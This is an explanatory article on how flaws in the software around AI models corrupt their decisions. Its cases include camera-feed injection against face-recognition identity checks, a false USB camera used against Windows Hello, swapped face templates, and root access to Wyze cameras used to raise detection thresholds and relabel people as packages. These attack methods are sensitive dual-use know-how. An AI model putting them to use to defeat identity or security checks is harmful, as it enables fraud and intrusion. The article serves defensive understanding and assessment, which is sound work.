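# Security flaws in the software around AI models, and how they corrupt AI decisions

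## The software around a model and the ways it fails

A deployed AI model is one part of a larger program. Other software reads a camera or microphone, turns the signal into numbers, runs the model on them and acts on the result. The software stack is all the code that the deployed model depends on, from the firmware inside the sensor to the program that unlocks a door or sends an alarm. Like any large body of code, it contains mistakes, and some of them let an outsider change the model's input or how its output is used.

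Neither machine-learning security nor traditional cybersecurity fully covers this subject. Research on machine-learning security has mostly examined weaknesses in what models learn. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, explicitly leaves attacks on the platform beneath a model to traditional cybersecurity. But Stevens, Hong and colleagues (2017) point out in *Summoning Demons* that traditional cybersecurity has focused mainly on bugs that let an attacker take over a machine, and much less on bugs that let a program keep running but output the wrong label.

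### From the lens to the alert

In a door camera that alerts its owner when a person walks up the path, the image sensor turns light into digital readings. Firmware, the program built into the device, sets the exposure and compresses the readings into a video stream. The stream travels over a cable or Wi-Fi to the computer that runs the model, which may be a chip in the same casing or a server in another country. A decoder on that computer expands each compressed frame into a grid of pixels. Preprocessing shrinks the grid to the size the model takes and rescales the brightness values. A framework, meaning a library such as TensorFlow or PyTorch, carries out the model's arithmetic using the weights, the numbers that training produced. Post-processing turns the raw output into a score for "person" and discards duplicate detections. A last piece of code compares the score with a threshold and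 sends the alert if the score is high enough.

The company that sells the camera writes only a small part of this software. *Security Risks in Deep Learning Implementations* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2017) describes the application and its model as a top layer over the framework, which even in 2017 depended on scores of packages for reading media and doing numerical work. Developers often never look below the top layer.

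The whole chain fits on one line:

action = D(post(f(pre(decode(signal)))))

Here *signal* is the stream of bytes that arrives from the sensor through the firmware and the network. The function *decode* turns it into pixels, and *pre* turns the pixels into the numbers the model takes. The model is *f*, the arithmetic that the framework does with the weights. Running *f* on a new input is called inference. The function *post* turns the raw output into a score, and *D* is the code that acts on the score.

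In a hypothetical example, a person stands at the door, *post* returns a score of 0.8, and *D* sends an alert for any score of 0.5 or more. An attacker who wants to prevent the alert can interfere at several points.

| What the attacker changes | Where in the chain | Score that reaches D | Threshold | Alert? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 0.8 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Replaces the frame with a picture of an empty path | signal | 0.02 | 0.5 | No |
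| Alters the weights | f | 0.3 | 0.5 | No |
| Raises the threshold | D | 0.8 | 0.95 | No |
| Overwrites the result in memory | output of post | 0.1 | 0.5 | No |

With the raised threshold and the overwritten result, the model gave the right answer, but that answer had no effect. With the replaced frame, the model gave the right answer for the picture it received, which was the wrong picture. Only the altered weights make the model itself wrong, even though its training was sound. The failures also leave different traces. After the threshold change, a log of scores would still show 0.8 next to a missing alert, so an owner who read the log could find the fault. The records made after the frame swap all agree, so comparing them would not reveal it.

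Because the functions are nested, each receives only the output of the one inside it. If *decode* produces identical pixels for a person and for an empty path, no *f*, however accurate, can tell the two cases apart.

The formula doesn't show that several stages often run as one program and share its memory. A fault in *decode* can therefore change a number that belongs to *post*. Stevens and colleagues found such a case in Malheur, a tool that sorts reports on malicious software into families. A single corrupt archive could alter the table of features that Malheur held in memory, including the rows for files the attacker never touched.

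### The security terms

The CVE Program's *Terminology* page defines a vulnerability as a flaw in software, firmware, hardware or a service that someone can exploit to harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a component. For example, a door camera has a vulnerability if it installs any update file without checking who made it. An exploit is the input or program that uses the flaw, in this case a forged update.

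The CVE Program keeps the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities and numbers each one so that vendors and researchers can be sure they mean the same flaw. CVE-2016-1516, for instance, is a memory fault that Stevens and colleagues reported in OpenCV, a widely used library for reading and processing images.

A buffer is a fixed-size block of memory that a program sets aside for data. Memory corruption happens when a program writes to the wrong place in memory, often past the end of a buffer. MITRE's *CWE-787*, an entry in a public list of common programming weaknesses, gives the example of a program that stores four identification numbers in an array with room for three. C does not necessarily prevent the fourth write, which overwrites whatever is next in memory. This can change the score for "person" from 0.8 to some other number. It can also replace the address of the instruction the program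 will run next, which may let an attacker run code of their choice. Languages that manage their own memory, such as Java, largely prevent such overflows, but MITRE warns that they may still occur where these languages connect to native code. This warning is particularly relevant to AI systems because many developers write in Python but rely on compiled C and C++ code for decoding and arithmetic.

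Address randomisation is a common defence against such attacks. The operating system loads a program and its libraries at unpredictable positions, so an attacker who can write to memory does not know where the valuable targets are. A second bug that leaks an address removes that uncertainty. Stevens and colleagues ran the Malheur demonstration with address randomisation switched off, so an attacker on an ordinary machine would also have needed a leak.

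Root access is full administrative control of a device. Someone with root access to the door camera can replace its program, edit the threshold or watch the video. Remote code execution means making a distant machine run the attacker's commands, for example by sending a photo service a malformed picture that makes the service run them when it decodes the file. The two often go together, but remote commands normally run with the rights of the program the attacker broke into, which may fall well short of root.

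Fuzzing means testing a program with many automatically altered inputs to find failures. A fuzzer might take a valid photograph, change a few bytes, open the result in an image decoder, record whether the decoder crashes, and repeat this millions of times.

### A crash, a wrong answer, or the whole machine

An attack on the software stack can cause a crash, silently produce a wrong output, or give the attacker full control of the machine. A single bug may allow any of these, depending on what the attacker can write and where.

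A crash or a hang stops the system from answering. Xiao and colleagues made a sample sound classifier hang by giving it specially crafted audio files that sent a numerical library into an endless loop. If a door camera crashes, its owner gets no alerts, but the failure is easy to detect and someone can restart the camera.

Full control is the most powerful outcome because an attacker who can run any command can also achieve the others, by stopping the model or rewriting its results. Xiao and colleagues also gained full control, using a crafted image that made a sample image classifier open a remote command line for them. Security tools focus most on detecting this kind of attack.

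A silently wrong output falls between a hang and a takeover. The system keeps running and its answers look normal, but one of them is false. Xiao and colleagues describe two ways an attacker could cause this through memory corruption. The attacker could overwrite the classification result, or divert the program so that it skips part of the model or runs the parts out of order. Xiao and colleagues carried out the hang and the takeover, but they only proposed these two attacks as possibilities.

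Silent errors are the hardest to notice, even when no attacker is involved. *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks* (2021), a study of Keras and TensorFlow, defines them as wrong computation or behaviour without a crash, a hang or an error message. A tester can recognise a crash without knowing anything about the program, but has to know the right output to recognise a wrong one. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) sorts silent bugs into nine categories and concludes that no universal check can reliably catch them all, because each check depends on what the function should have returned for the given input. A tester can work out the correct result of a framework's matrix multiplication, but has no recorded correct answer to compare with a door camera's output, because the model was used to supply that answer.

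Models also make mistakes when no one is attacking them, which can hide an attack. If a camera already misses one visitor in fifty on dark evenings, one more miss will not arouse suspicion. Xiao and colleagues list this among the open problems, because a group of inputs that the model gets wrong may point to an attack or merely to too little training. The usual bug-finding tools do not help much either. Many fuzzers are guided by code coverage, keeping the inputs that reach new parts of the program, but almost every picture given to an image classifier passes through the same layers of calculation.

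Bugs that silently corrupt a model's output have not always been treated as security problems. Stevens and colleagues found seven bugs in and around machine-learning software. The three that received CVE numbers allowed code execution or denial of service. Bugs that led only to wrong predictions or wrong groupings received none, and the maintainers marked many of them as not worth fixing. Such bugs should qualify under the CVE Program's definition, which includes harm to integrity. This was a small sample from nearly a decade ago, and practice may have changed, but it suggests that early counts of CVE entries understate silent errors.

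### How adversarial examples differ

The best-known way to fool a model is the adversarial example, an input altered to exploit what the model has learned. According to NIST, the change is often so small that a person still recognises the picture, but the model assigns it to a class the attacker chose. In the notation above, every function computes what its programmers intended, and the weakness lies in *f*.

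An attacker needs information about the model to build an adversarial input. In the white-box setting, the attacker has full access to the model, including its architecture and weights, and calculates which change to the input moves the output most. In the black-box setting, the attacker can only submit inputs and read the answers, and recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. The attacker often needs access only to the input, and a sticker on a road sign or a printed pair of spectacle frames can be enough.

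An attacker who targets the software has to understand the decoder or the settings file, and much of that code is open source. He may not need to know anything about the model's weights. Stevens and colleagues used a fuzzer to alter a portrait so that OpenCV no longer detected the face. The fuzzer tried 10.1 million versions on their own machine, and the finished picture worked at the first attempt. It exploited a fault in how OpenCV rendered the file and, they write, did not depend on the learned model.

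*Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020) reports that in tests on deployed systems with millions of users, attackers seldom succeeded on the first try, even when they knew every component thoroughly. The paper suggests cutting off a user after several suspicious inputs. This would hinder an attack that needs hundreds of queries, but it would not stop a malicious file that works the first time.

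Plain attacks also deserve to be taken seriously because they take less effort. Evtimov and colleagues observe that an attacker who can alter the pixels directly can replace the whole image, which is far easier than designing an adversarial patch. Real attackers seem to favour simple methods too. NIST cites a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages in which researchers went through 4,600 samples that the detector had marked uncertain and identified 100 adversarial ones. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred their images, and none had used the optimisation methods common in the research literature. This shows that attackers will use an easier method when one is available, but not that software exploits are common, since these attacks still targeted the model through its input.

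The remedies differ too. Adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples with their correct labels to the training data, is among the most promising defenses against such examples, though it gives only partial protection and tends to reduce accuracy. Retraining of any kind changes the weights inside *f* but leaves *decode*, *post* and *D* as they were, so it does not fix the overflow in the decoder. It can make up for a preprocessing step that distorts every picture in the same way, but not for a value that an attacker writes into memory after the model has finished. Evtimov and colleagues found that vulnerabilities often came from the logic that combined several models' outputs, and that making each model more accurate likewise did not fix them.

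A software patch can remove a flaw completely, as happened with Malheur's corrupt archives. Patches don't fix the model's learned weaknesses, which can be slow to correct. Evtimov and colleagues describe systems in which the code that used the old model's outputs relied on them following a certain distribution, so engineers had to run the old and new versions side by side before switching.

### What the attacker can reach

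How much an attack matters depends heavily on what access the attacker needs to begin with. The published cases involve five kinds of access.

| Access | What it allows | With the door camera |
|---|---|---|
| Sending a file | Supplying an image, recording or model file that the system opens | Uploading a picture to the service that stores known faces |
| Standing near the device | Reaching it with light, sound or radio, or touching it | Shining a projector at the lens |
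| Sharing its network | Sending it traffic, or interfering with its traffic | Joining the household Wi-Fi |
| Sharing its hardware | Running a separate program on the same processor or graphics card | Renting time on the cloud machine that runs the model |
| Running code on it | Giving commands on the device itself, with or without root access | Editing the alert threshold |

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security engineers already use, classifies attacks by how close the attacker must be, as network, adjacent, local or physical (OpenSSF, *Adjacent Attacker*, 2024). These categories fit AI systems only roughly. In version 4.0, as quoted in Docs.rs' *cvss 2.2.0*, "local" covers both a person at the keyboard and a stranger who tricks somebody into opening a malicious document. "Adjacent" includes both Bluetooth range and the local network. There is no separate category for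 an attacker who shares a graphics card with another customer.

Attackers can also gain more access during an attack, so the table describes the access they start with. If a malformed picture allows remote code execution, an attacker who could only send a file can now run code on the machine. *Threat Modeling for AI* (2025) notes more generally that conventional flaws can serve as entry points for attacks on the AI itself.

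A fair objection to much of this research is that the attacker it assumes could do the same harm more simply. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) examines a published attack on a medical detection model and finds that it would need help from the hospital's technical staff, who could bypass the model entirely. The paper is about adversarial examples, but the objection applies equally to software attacks that begin with root access. A burglar who controls a security camera, for example, could switch it off instead of altering its model's weights. The best reason to alter the weights is stealth, because the owner will investigate a dead camera, while one that streams normal video and misses a single visitor may stay in place for years. This reason holds only where the attacker gains something from staying hidden, which is not the case in some demonstrations.

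Even a closed design can be attacked. A camera wired directly to its model accepts no files from outsiders, and Xiao and colleagues agree that this greatly reduces the risk of malformed input. But an attacker may still compromise the sensor. If the camera sends its pictures to a server, an attacker can also work out the protocol and send his own pictures to the server.

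## False camera feeds in face recognition

Banks, tax offices and laptops can check identity by comparing a camera picture with a face on record. In a remote check, the person being checked uses their own camera, so an impostor can replace the picture before the face-matching model receives it. ISO/IEC's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025), a working draft of an international standard, defines this kind of injection attack as replacing the captured sample before the system extracts features from it. Holding a printed photo or a mask up to a working camera is a presentation attack, which other standards cover.

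A face-matching model turns a picture x into a list of numbers, f(x). The system compares this with t, the stored list for the claimed person, which engineers call a template. It accepts the person if

s(f(x), t) ≥ τ

where s measures how similar the two lists are and τ is a threshold. In a hypothetical system with a threshold of 0.7, the real account holder scores 0.9. An old recording of the account holder also scores about 0.9, because it shows the same face. As with the replaced frame in the door-camera example, the model works as designed, so a more accurate one would not help. The formula has no term for when someone filmed x or which device it came from, so other software has to establish that.

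### How an application gets its camera

An application normally gets camera frames through the operating system rather than directly from the image sensor. It opens a camera from the system's list of available ones and receives frames through a standard interface that hides the differences between makes. The list includes any program that has registered itself as a camera. These virtual cameras have ordinary uses, such as adding an artificial background to a video call.

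An impostor can load a stolen or generated recording into a virtual camera. *Virtual camera detection* (2025) also describes a live version of this attack, in which a real camera films the impostor, software swaps in the victim's face, and the virtual camera outputs the altered video.

A physical device can also impersonate a camera. When someone plugs in a USB device, it sends the computer a description of itself. Tsarfati (2023) points out in *Bypassing Windows Hello Without Masks or Plastic Surgery* that the USB specification defines no way to verify this description. A small circuit board can send the same description as a commercial webcam and then send any pictures stored on it.

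Phones make the substitution harder because their operating systems give priority to the built-in camera. According to the ISO/IEC draft, the attacker may need root access and some skill in reverse-engineering mobile apps. They can then install a hook, code that intercepts the app's request for a frame and returns a different one. They can also run the app in an emulator, a desktop program that imitates a phone. Ready-made tools reduce the skill required. *This Android toolkit feeds fake selfies to KYC systems* (Okunytė, 2026) describes one, found by Cybernews researchers, that passes off fake photos and videos as a live camera feed. KYC, short for "know your customer", refers to the identity checks that financial firms carry out on new clients.

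Root access is normally hard for an attacker to get, but here the attacker already owns the phone. They can take their time changing its software, practise on it, and discard it afterwards.

### The tax-invoice fraud

The best-known criminal case took place in Shanghai. China's tax authority issues invoices to track payments and curb evasion, and a government platform used face recognition to verify applicants. A criminal group got past the face check so that its shell company could issue fake invoices to clients. Prosecutors valued the invoices at 500 million yuan ($76.2 million), according to South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters*, which relayed a March 2021 report in the Xinhua Daily Telegraph. The group had operated since 2018. In January 2021, Shanghai prosecutors announced that they had prosecuted two people, surnamed Wu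 and Zhou. The newspaper reported no verdict or sentence.

The group bought high-definition photographs and personal information on an online black market. An app animated the photographs so that the people in them appeared to nod, shake their heads, blink and open their mouths. The group then used a phone with hijacked camera software. One suspect said the camera did not start during the check, and that the platform received the finished video instead and accepted that he was in front of the camera.

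This account comes from prosecutors and an unnamed suspect, and it doesn't include the number of failed attempts. It does establish that the method worked against a check that required movement, often enough to support a business for more than two years.

MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists the fraud as *Camera Hijack Attack on Facial Recognition System*. In its account, the attackers present the generated video through a virtual camera app, pass as the victim and send invoices from inside the tax system. AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, states that the two people fraudulently collected $77 million, but that is roughly the value of the invoices. The South China Morning Post describes the group's gains only as millions of yuan. AVID also files the case under adversarial examples. The label fits poorly, because nothing in the prosecutors' account suggests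 that the group exploited a weakness in what the face matcher had learned. The group got past the movement check with a video that contained the requested movements.

### Windows Hello and the false USB camera

Windows Hello lets people sign in to a Windows computer with their face. It needs a camera with colour and infrared sensors. In 2021 Omer Tsarfati of the security firm CyberArk built a USB device that imitated such a camera and used it to get past the login screen.

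Tsarfati tested which frames the login relied on by sending valid infrared frames of the target together with colour frames of SpongeBob SquarePants. The login succeeded, so the colour frames had made no difference. One infrared frame failed on its own but worked when he added a completely black one. He suspected that an anti-spoofing measure checked for a change between consecutive frames, but he did not test this.

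The underlying flaw was that Windows relied on an external device to establish who was sitting at the computer. Tsarfati argues that a password typed on a USB keyboard is different because the person typing has to know it already, whereas anyone can see a face.

Microsoft's *KB5005478—Windows Hello CVE-2021-34466* (2021) lists the attack's requirements as full physical possession of the victim's computer, a custom-built camera device, infrared images of the victim, and a victim who had already set up face login. An attacker could take the infrared picture by hiding a camera in a lift or walking past the victim with one. Converting an ordinary photograph into a convincing infrared image would be much harder, and CyberArk did not test enough to know whether it would work. CyberArk had no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside the laboratory.

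On 13 July 2021, Microsoft released a fix that made Windows accept only trusted cameras for face login. Existing users had to enter their PIN once, while Windows automatically trusted the camera that new users enrolled with. An optional setting blocks all external cameras for face login but leaves them available to other programs. Microsoft also recommended Enhanced Sign-in Security, a protected mode that requires special hardware, drivers and firmware installed at the factory.

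In August 2021 Tsarfati added that an attacker could probably still get past the list of trusted cameras by duplicating an external camera that the computer already trusted. The block on external cameras prevents this, but it also stops people from logging in by face if their only suitable camera plugs in by USB.

### Changing the stored face instead

Face login also depends on t, the stored template. In 2025, researchers at the German security firm ERNW altered the templates in Windows Hello for Business, the version for company networks, without tampering with the camera. A successful face match in this version unlocks a cryptographic key on the computer, and the key signs a login request to the company's identity server. *Windows Hello for Business* (2025), on ERNW's blog Insinuator, describes the connection between recognising the person and using the key as loose.

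Each record in the template database links an encrypted template to an account. The researchers enrolled two people on one computer, a local administrator and a user of the company network. The researchers then swapped the account identifiers in the two records and recalculated the checksum meant to reveal tampering. After that, each person's face opened the other's account. The camera had sent genuine pictures and the model had matched each face to the right template, but the template was linked to the wrong account.

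Encryption did not prevent this because Windows has to open the database before anyone has entered a secret. Everything needed to derive the key is therefore on the computer, where an administrator can get it. Storing the key in the computer's security chip would not help much, since Windows would still have to obtain it without a secret from the user, such as a PIN. Deriving a key from the face itself is a research topic, and the ERNW researchers expect adopting it would require a massive overhaul of the system.

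The attack requires administrator rights on the computer, which makes it much less accessible than one using a virtual camera. Beyond those rights, the attacker gains another person's identity on the company network, but an earlier method already allowed this. According to Insinuator, Dirk-jan Mollema and Ceri Coburn showed in 2024 how a local administrator could decrypt the data protecting an enrolled user's login certificate and sign in as that user without presenting a face.

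ERNW's researchers did not expect Microsoft to redesign the system, because Enhanced Sign-in Security can already mitigate the problem. But Petri's *Critical Vulnerability in Windows Hello for Business Could Allow Unauthorized Device Access* notes that not all devices support it.

| | Tax-invoice fraud | False USB camera | Swapped templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker changed | The picture, x | The picture, x | The stored template's owner, t |
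| Access required | His own phone, plus bought photographs | The victim's computer and an infrared image | Administrator rights on the computer |
| Use | Crime, from 2018 | Demonstration, 2021 | Demonstration, 2025 |

### The evidence from 2025 and 2026

Criminals continue to use false feeds against remote identity checks. Biometric Update's *AI fraud pushes identity defenses toward IAD and continuous verification* (2026) reports that police in Spain arrested a man they accuse of posing as 30 people in 38 attempts to obtain false digital certificates. He allegedly combined camera injection with a live face swap and used special lighting to imitate the security features of identity documents. A brief lag in the video exposed his real face.

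Mitchell (2025) reports in *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools* that testers at iProov used widely available face-swap and virtual camera software to pass a mobile identity check under a false identity. They did this in a test environment, and iProov sells protection against such attacks, so the result shows that the method can work but not how often it does.

The published numbers are weaker evidence than the cases. CyberSec24's *Deepfake ID Checks Surge as Driver's Licenses Are Targeted* (2026) cites a finding by Entrust, another seller of identity checks, that deepfake detections rose 165% in a year. Detections can rise because there are more attacks, because the company checks more people, or because its detector has improved. The count also includes deepfakes shown to a real camera, which don't involve a false feed.

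In a market report, Biometric Update and the research firm Goode Intelligence forecast that injection attempts would grow from 122 million in 2026 to more than 301 million in 2028, leading to more than four billion detection checks a year. Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments* cites the same report but gives four billion as the number of attacks. That figure is widely repeated, but it appears to confuse checks with attacks.

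Vendors' test results also need careful reading, because accuracy means little without the separate error rates and the share of impostors. Liang (2026), in *Hong Kong banks test AI deepfake detection in HKMA sandbox*, reports that Ping An claimed more than 96% accuracy in a trial scheme run by Hong Kong's banking regulator. Suppose a detector is right 96% of the time about both impostors and genuine customers, and that 100 of 100,000 applicants are impostors. It would flag 96 impostors and 3,996 genuine customers, so only about one flag in 43 would be correct.

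Two companies cite results from outside testers. iProov's *Injection Attack Resilience in Liveness* claims that its product blocked every injection attempt in 40 days of independent testing and wrongly rejected 1.3% of genuine users. Biometric Update's *Innovatrics strengthens biometric defenses with PAD, injection attack validation* describes a 16-day assessment in which the hacking firm Citadelo, working without source code or internal documents, failed to get past Innovatrics' face check. These results are more informative than a count of detections because the testers were trying to break the product. But the companies chose to announce them, and vendors have little reason to publicise failed tests. None of these figures measures the share of real attacks that succeed.

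### Liveness checks and random challenges

A liveness check looks for signs of a living person in front of the camera, such as blinking or natural skin texture. It can stop presentation attacks, such as a printed photograph or a mask, and testers measure how well it does so using the ISO/IEC 30107-3 standard. But a genuine recording of the victim also contains real skin and blinks. In *Your liveness check passed. Was there ever a camera?*, Haider warns that passing a presentation-attack test does not prove protection against injection, and vice versa. He works for an identity-checking company, but the standards also distinguish between the two kinds of attack.

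Random challenges make old recordings less useful. The system might ask the user to turn left, smile and blink in a random order. Five different actions can come in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 orders, so an impostor with one finished video would have a 1 in 120 chance of matching the requested order. With ten tries the chance rises to about 8%, so limiting attempts also matters. The ISO/IEC draft suggests more than a hundred possible orders. It also requires the server to choose the order and protect it in transit, because an impostor who controls the phone could otherwise read or change the instructions.

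The figure of 1 in 120 overstates the strength of the defence, though. An impostor could record five clips, one for each action, and play them in whatever order the server requests. A detector might notice the cuts between them.

Live face swapping removes even this difficulty, because the impostor performs the actions himself and the software transfers them to the victim's face. Biometric Update's *New deepfake tool shows why face alone is no longer proof* describes JINKUSU CAM, a face-swapping tool that criminals can buy. The ISO/IEC draft suggests asking the user to move an object in front of the face, which makes visible defects in a swapped face more likely. This helps only while face-swapping software handles such movements badly.

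A system can also challenge the camera instead of the person, for example by changing its focus in a random pattern and checking that the picture blurs and sharpens to match. A recording will not respond to the focus commands. An impostor who intercepts them could imitate the effect, but would have to do so quickly and convincingly. This defence is weakest in browsers, because a web page has less control over a camera than a mobile app does.

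### Checking the source of the video

Other defences have the app check the device for signs of tampering, such as a known virtual camera, an emulator or root access. This catches many ready-made tools with little inconvenience to honest users. But the check runs on hardware the impostor controls, and he may be able to change its result. In the most demanding tests at the laboratory iBeta, testers similarly alter the phone's camera service and the core of its operating system to replace the video, according to Biometric Update's sponsored article *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026).

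In camera attestation, the camera uses a secret key to prove that it is a particular genuine device, so copying a webcam's name and description is no longer enough to impersonate it. The proof covers the pictures only if the camera also protects them on their way to the system that checks them. Attestation would stop an ordinary virtual camera or a copied USB camera, provided the key stayed secret. It would not stop somebody from holding a screen in front of the genuine camera, so the system would still need a liveness check. Attestation would also fail if an attacker took over the camera's firmware.

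Few consumer cameras offer such protection. Biometric Update reports that experts at the European Association for Biometrics consider attestation in camera firmware technically possible but unlikely to become mandatory soon. A company can require its staff to use approved laptops, but a bank that wants customers to open accounts from home has to accept the phones and webcams they already own.

Banks can also use evidence other than the video. Haider cites a 2024 alert from FinCEN, the US agency that combats financial crime, which lists the use of a third-party webcam plugin during live verification as a warning sign. The plugin may have an innocent explanation, since many people use virtual cameras at work. Haider recommends a second check through another channel for doubtful cases. Haider also recommends low limits on new accounts, which reduce what an impostor can steal if the false feed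 goes undetected.

### What the standards test

CEN/TS 18099 is a European specification for testing these defences. CEN's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024) records its approval on 13 October 2024 for an initial period of three years. Its planned international successor, ISO/IEC 25456, was a working draft in mid-2026, and iBeta expects publication in 2027. The details below come from its first draft, dated April 2025, and may change.

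At the "substantial" level, the draft requires testers to try at least ten kinds of false sample and two injection methods, over about 25 person-days. The "high" level requires fifteen kinds, three injection methods and at least 30 days. Testers also run at least 300 legitimate transactions to check that the product does not block attacks by rejecting everyone. The recommended maximum rate of false rejections is 15%.

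If an attack succeeds, the testers add up points for the effort it took to devise it and the effort it takes to repeat it. The table applies the draft's scores to two hypothetical attacks. It omits criteria that score zero for both, such as supervision by a human operator.

| Effort (devise + repeat) | Virtual camera with a photo from a social network | Purpose-built false camera with a covertly filmed face |
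|---|---|---|
| Time | 3 + 3 | 10 + 6 |
| Expertise | 2 + 2 | 7 + 4 |
| Equipment | 0 + 0 | 4 + 6 |
| Obtaining the face | 0 + 0 | 0 + 4 |
| Total | 10 | 41 |
| Level of attack | Basic | High |

A product fails if an attack rated at or below the level of the evaluation succeeds against it. If it stops the first attack but not the second, it can still pass at the substantial level, and the draft treats the second attack as residual risk. This is a reasonable way to match a product to likely attackers, but a buyer who sees only the word "pass" could easily misread the result.

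SIS's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2026), the Swedish edition of CEN/TS 18099, excludes presentation-attack testing and the evaluation of cryptographic mechanisms such as secure chips. The ISO/IEC draft has the same exclusions. A bank that relies on camera attestation therefore needs separate evidence that the cryptography is sound.

An attack's score can also fall as tools improve, because an attack that needed several experts one year may need only someone who can buy the right tool the next. A product that passed despite that attack could then fail the same evaluation, even though its own code hasn't changed.

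## Attacks on the device that runs the model

An impostor who sends a false picture to an identity check usually owns the phone he uses, but a burglar who wants to get past a home security camera has to hack someone else's device. If he succeeds, he can change the settings that turn the model's scores into alerts, without altering the picture or the model.

Tracey, Schulz and colleagues (2024) at HiddenLayer, an AI security company, did this to Wyze's inexpensive home cameras, which detect people on the device itself. In *AI'll Be Watching You*, they examined the V3, V3 Pro and V4 cameras and ran their detection tests with the V3 Pro's software.

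### From a Wi-Fi name to root access

When an owner sets up one of these cameras, the Wyze app passes it the name of the home Wi-Fi network. The V3 Pro reads the name from a QR code on the phone's screen, and the V4 receives it over Bluetooth. The camera then looks for the network by running a system command with the name pasted into it. Wyze's code did not check the name for characters with a special meaning in commands. This allowed an attack called command injection, in which a specially written name could end the intended command early and add another, which the camera ran with root access.

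The researchers spotted the problem in the V3 Pro's logs, which recorded the commands the camera ran. The camera encrypted those logs, but the key was in the firmware and was the same on the other Wyze cameras the researchers checked. Wyze patched the flaw in January 2024, before the researchers could report it. They had not updated their own camera, so they could still use the flaw to explore the device.

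### Changing thresholds and labels

On the V3 Pro, one program runs the camera and another runs the person detector. The camera program copies a frame into a block of memory that both programs can read, adding a short header with the time and the image size. The detector sends back a label and a position for each object it finds in the frame. Two settings files stored with the detector list its five labels (person, vehicle, pet, package and face) and their score thresholds.

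With root access, the researchers could edit these files. They suppressed detections by changing the thresholds and made a person appear as a package by changing the labels. They did not change the weights, so in the notation of the first section, the attack changed *post* but not *f*.

The camera program could not detect the change because the detector's replies contained no scores, so a "package" that the model had scored as a person looked like any other package. A log of scores would have exposed the change, as in the door-camera example, but the researchers had to modify the detector to make it print them.

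A very high threshold silences the person alert for everyone, including residents, who may wonder why the camera never reports them. After a label swap, the camera still reports something whenever a person walks past, so it seems to be working. Neither edit alters the video, so anyone watching it would see the intruder.

It is unclear how long the edits would last. Another program on the camera downloads the detector's files from Wyze into a temporary folder, so a fresh download would presumably restore the original settings, but the study does not report testing this.

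### Printed pictures held up to the same camera

Tracey and colleagues also tried to fool the detector without changing its settings. On a computer, they pasted pictures of other objects onto photographs of people and ran the results through the camera's detector to find which pictures, in which positions, lowered the person score most. They then printed the most effective pictures and held them up in front of the camera.

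| What the detector received | Score for "person" | Other detection | Person alert at 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person holding a picture of a car | No detection | Vehicle, 0.87 | No |
| The same image with the car masked out | 0.82 | – | Yes |
| Person holding a picture of a dog | 0.45 | Pet, 0.74 | No |
| The same image with the dog masked out | 0.81 | – | Yes |

A large poster hides part of the body, which could lower the score whatever is printed on it. The masked images control for this. The detector still found the person when a blank area covered the same part of the body, so the car and the dog must have made the difference.

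This evidence comes from a few photographs, and the effect varied with the picture's angle and its distance from the camera. The researchers concluded that the pictures were too unreliable for a real attack. The dog picture worked by a margin of only 0.05 and would have failed if Wyze had set the threshold at 0.4.

An edited threshold works no matter how a visitor stands or what they carry, and it would also work for every later visitor. Someone with a poster has to hold it correctly all the way to the door.

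The software attack is therefore more reliable, but it requires root access, while the poster requires no access. The study doesn't establish which attack is easier, because that depends on how hard it is to get into the camera. Retraining the detector on pictures of people holding posters might defeat the car and dog posters, but it wouldn't protect against an edited settings file.

### How hard it was to get in

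The Wi-Fi flaw was hard to use against a stranger. The attacker had to reach the camera during setup, and on the V3 Pro the malicious name also kept the camera off Wi-Fi until the researchers configured the connection by hand. They worked only on their own cameras. SC Media's *AI trickery* (2024), a report from the DEF CON hacker conference, says they considered the work too impractical to threaten camera owners. GCVE's *CVE-2024-37066* (2024), a copy of the public record for the V4 flaw, includes an assessment by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, which listed no known exploitation on the day the record appeared.

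Published severity scores for the V4 flaw differ. HiddenLayer's *Crafted WiFI network name (SSID) leads to arbitrary command injection* (2024) gives it 6.8 out of 10 and classes the required access as physical. INCIBE's *CVE-2024-37066* (2024), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists 8.8. Changing "physical" to "adjacent" in HiddenLayer's assessment raises the score to 8.8, which may explain the gap. An attacker within Bluetooth range can exploit the flaw without touching the camera, but only while somebody is setting it up.

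Other flaws have given root access to a Wyze camera without the setup step. Bitdefender's *Notes on ThroughTek Kalay Vulnerabilities and Their Impact on the IoT Ecosystem* (2024) describes three that an attacker on the same local network could combine to take over a V3. One was a buffer overflow in the code that sets the camera's motion-detection zone. The V3 that Tracey and colleagues examined also held the detector's two settings files, so an attacker who got in this way could probably have edited them too. The affected companies have since released fixes.

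### A patched flaw returns in the next model

Wyze received an early warning about Wi-Fi names on 9 November 2023, according to Zero Day Initiative's *Wyze Cam v3 Wi-Fi SSID OS Command Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2024). Stefan Schiller of the software company Sonar had found the same kind of flaw in the V3 for the hacking contest Pwn2Own. Wyze's *Security-advisory* lists fixes for Wi-Fi name injection in seven products, including the V3 and the V3 Pro, between 18 and 24 January 2024.

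Wyze released the V4 in March 2024. The company had not yet published the camera's firmware, so Tracey and colleagues removed the memory chip from their only V4 and read its contents. In the same library, they found the flaw that Wyze had patched in the V3 Pro. Wyze fixed it on 11 July, and it became public eight days later as CVE-2024-37066.

The V4 camera saved the malicious name in its configuration, so the injected command survived a restart. HiddenLayer reports that one test left a camera restarting endlessly, and the researchers could not recover it.

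The published accounts don't explain why the flaw came back. Wyze's engineers may have based the V4's firmware on code from before January. Testing every new firmware version with a malicious network name would probably have caught the flaw before release.

The catalogue entry made it harder for owners to find out whether the flaw affected their devices. HiddenLayer's advisory lists the V4 with firmware up to version 4.52.4.9887, but the summary in the GCVE record lists a "V4 Pro" with versions before 4.50.4.9222.

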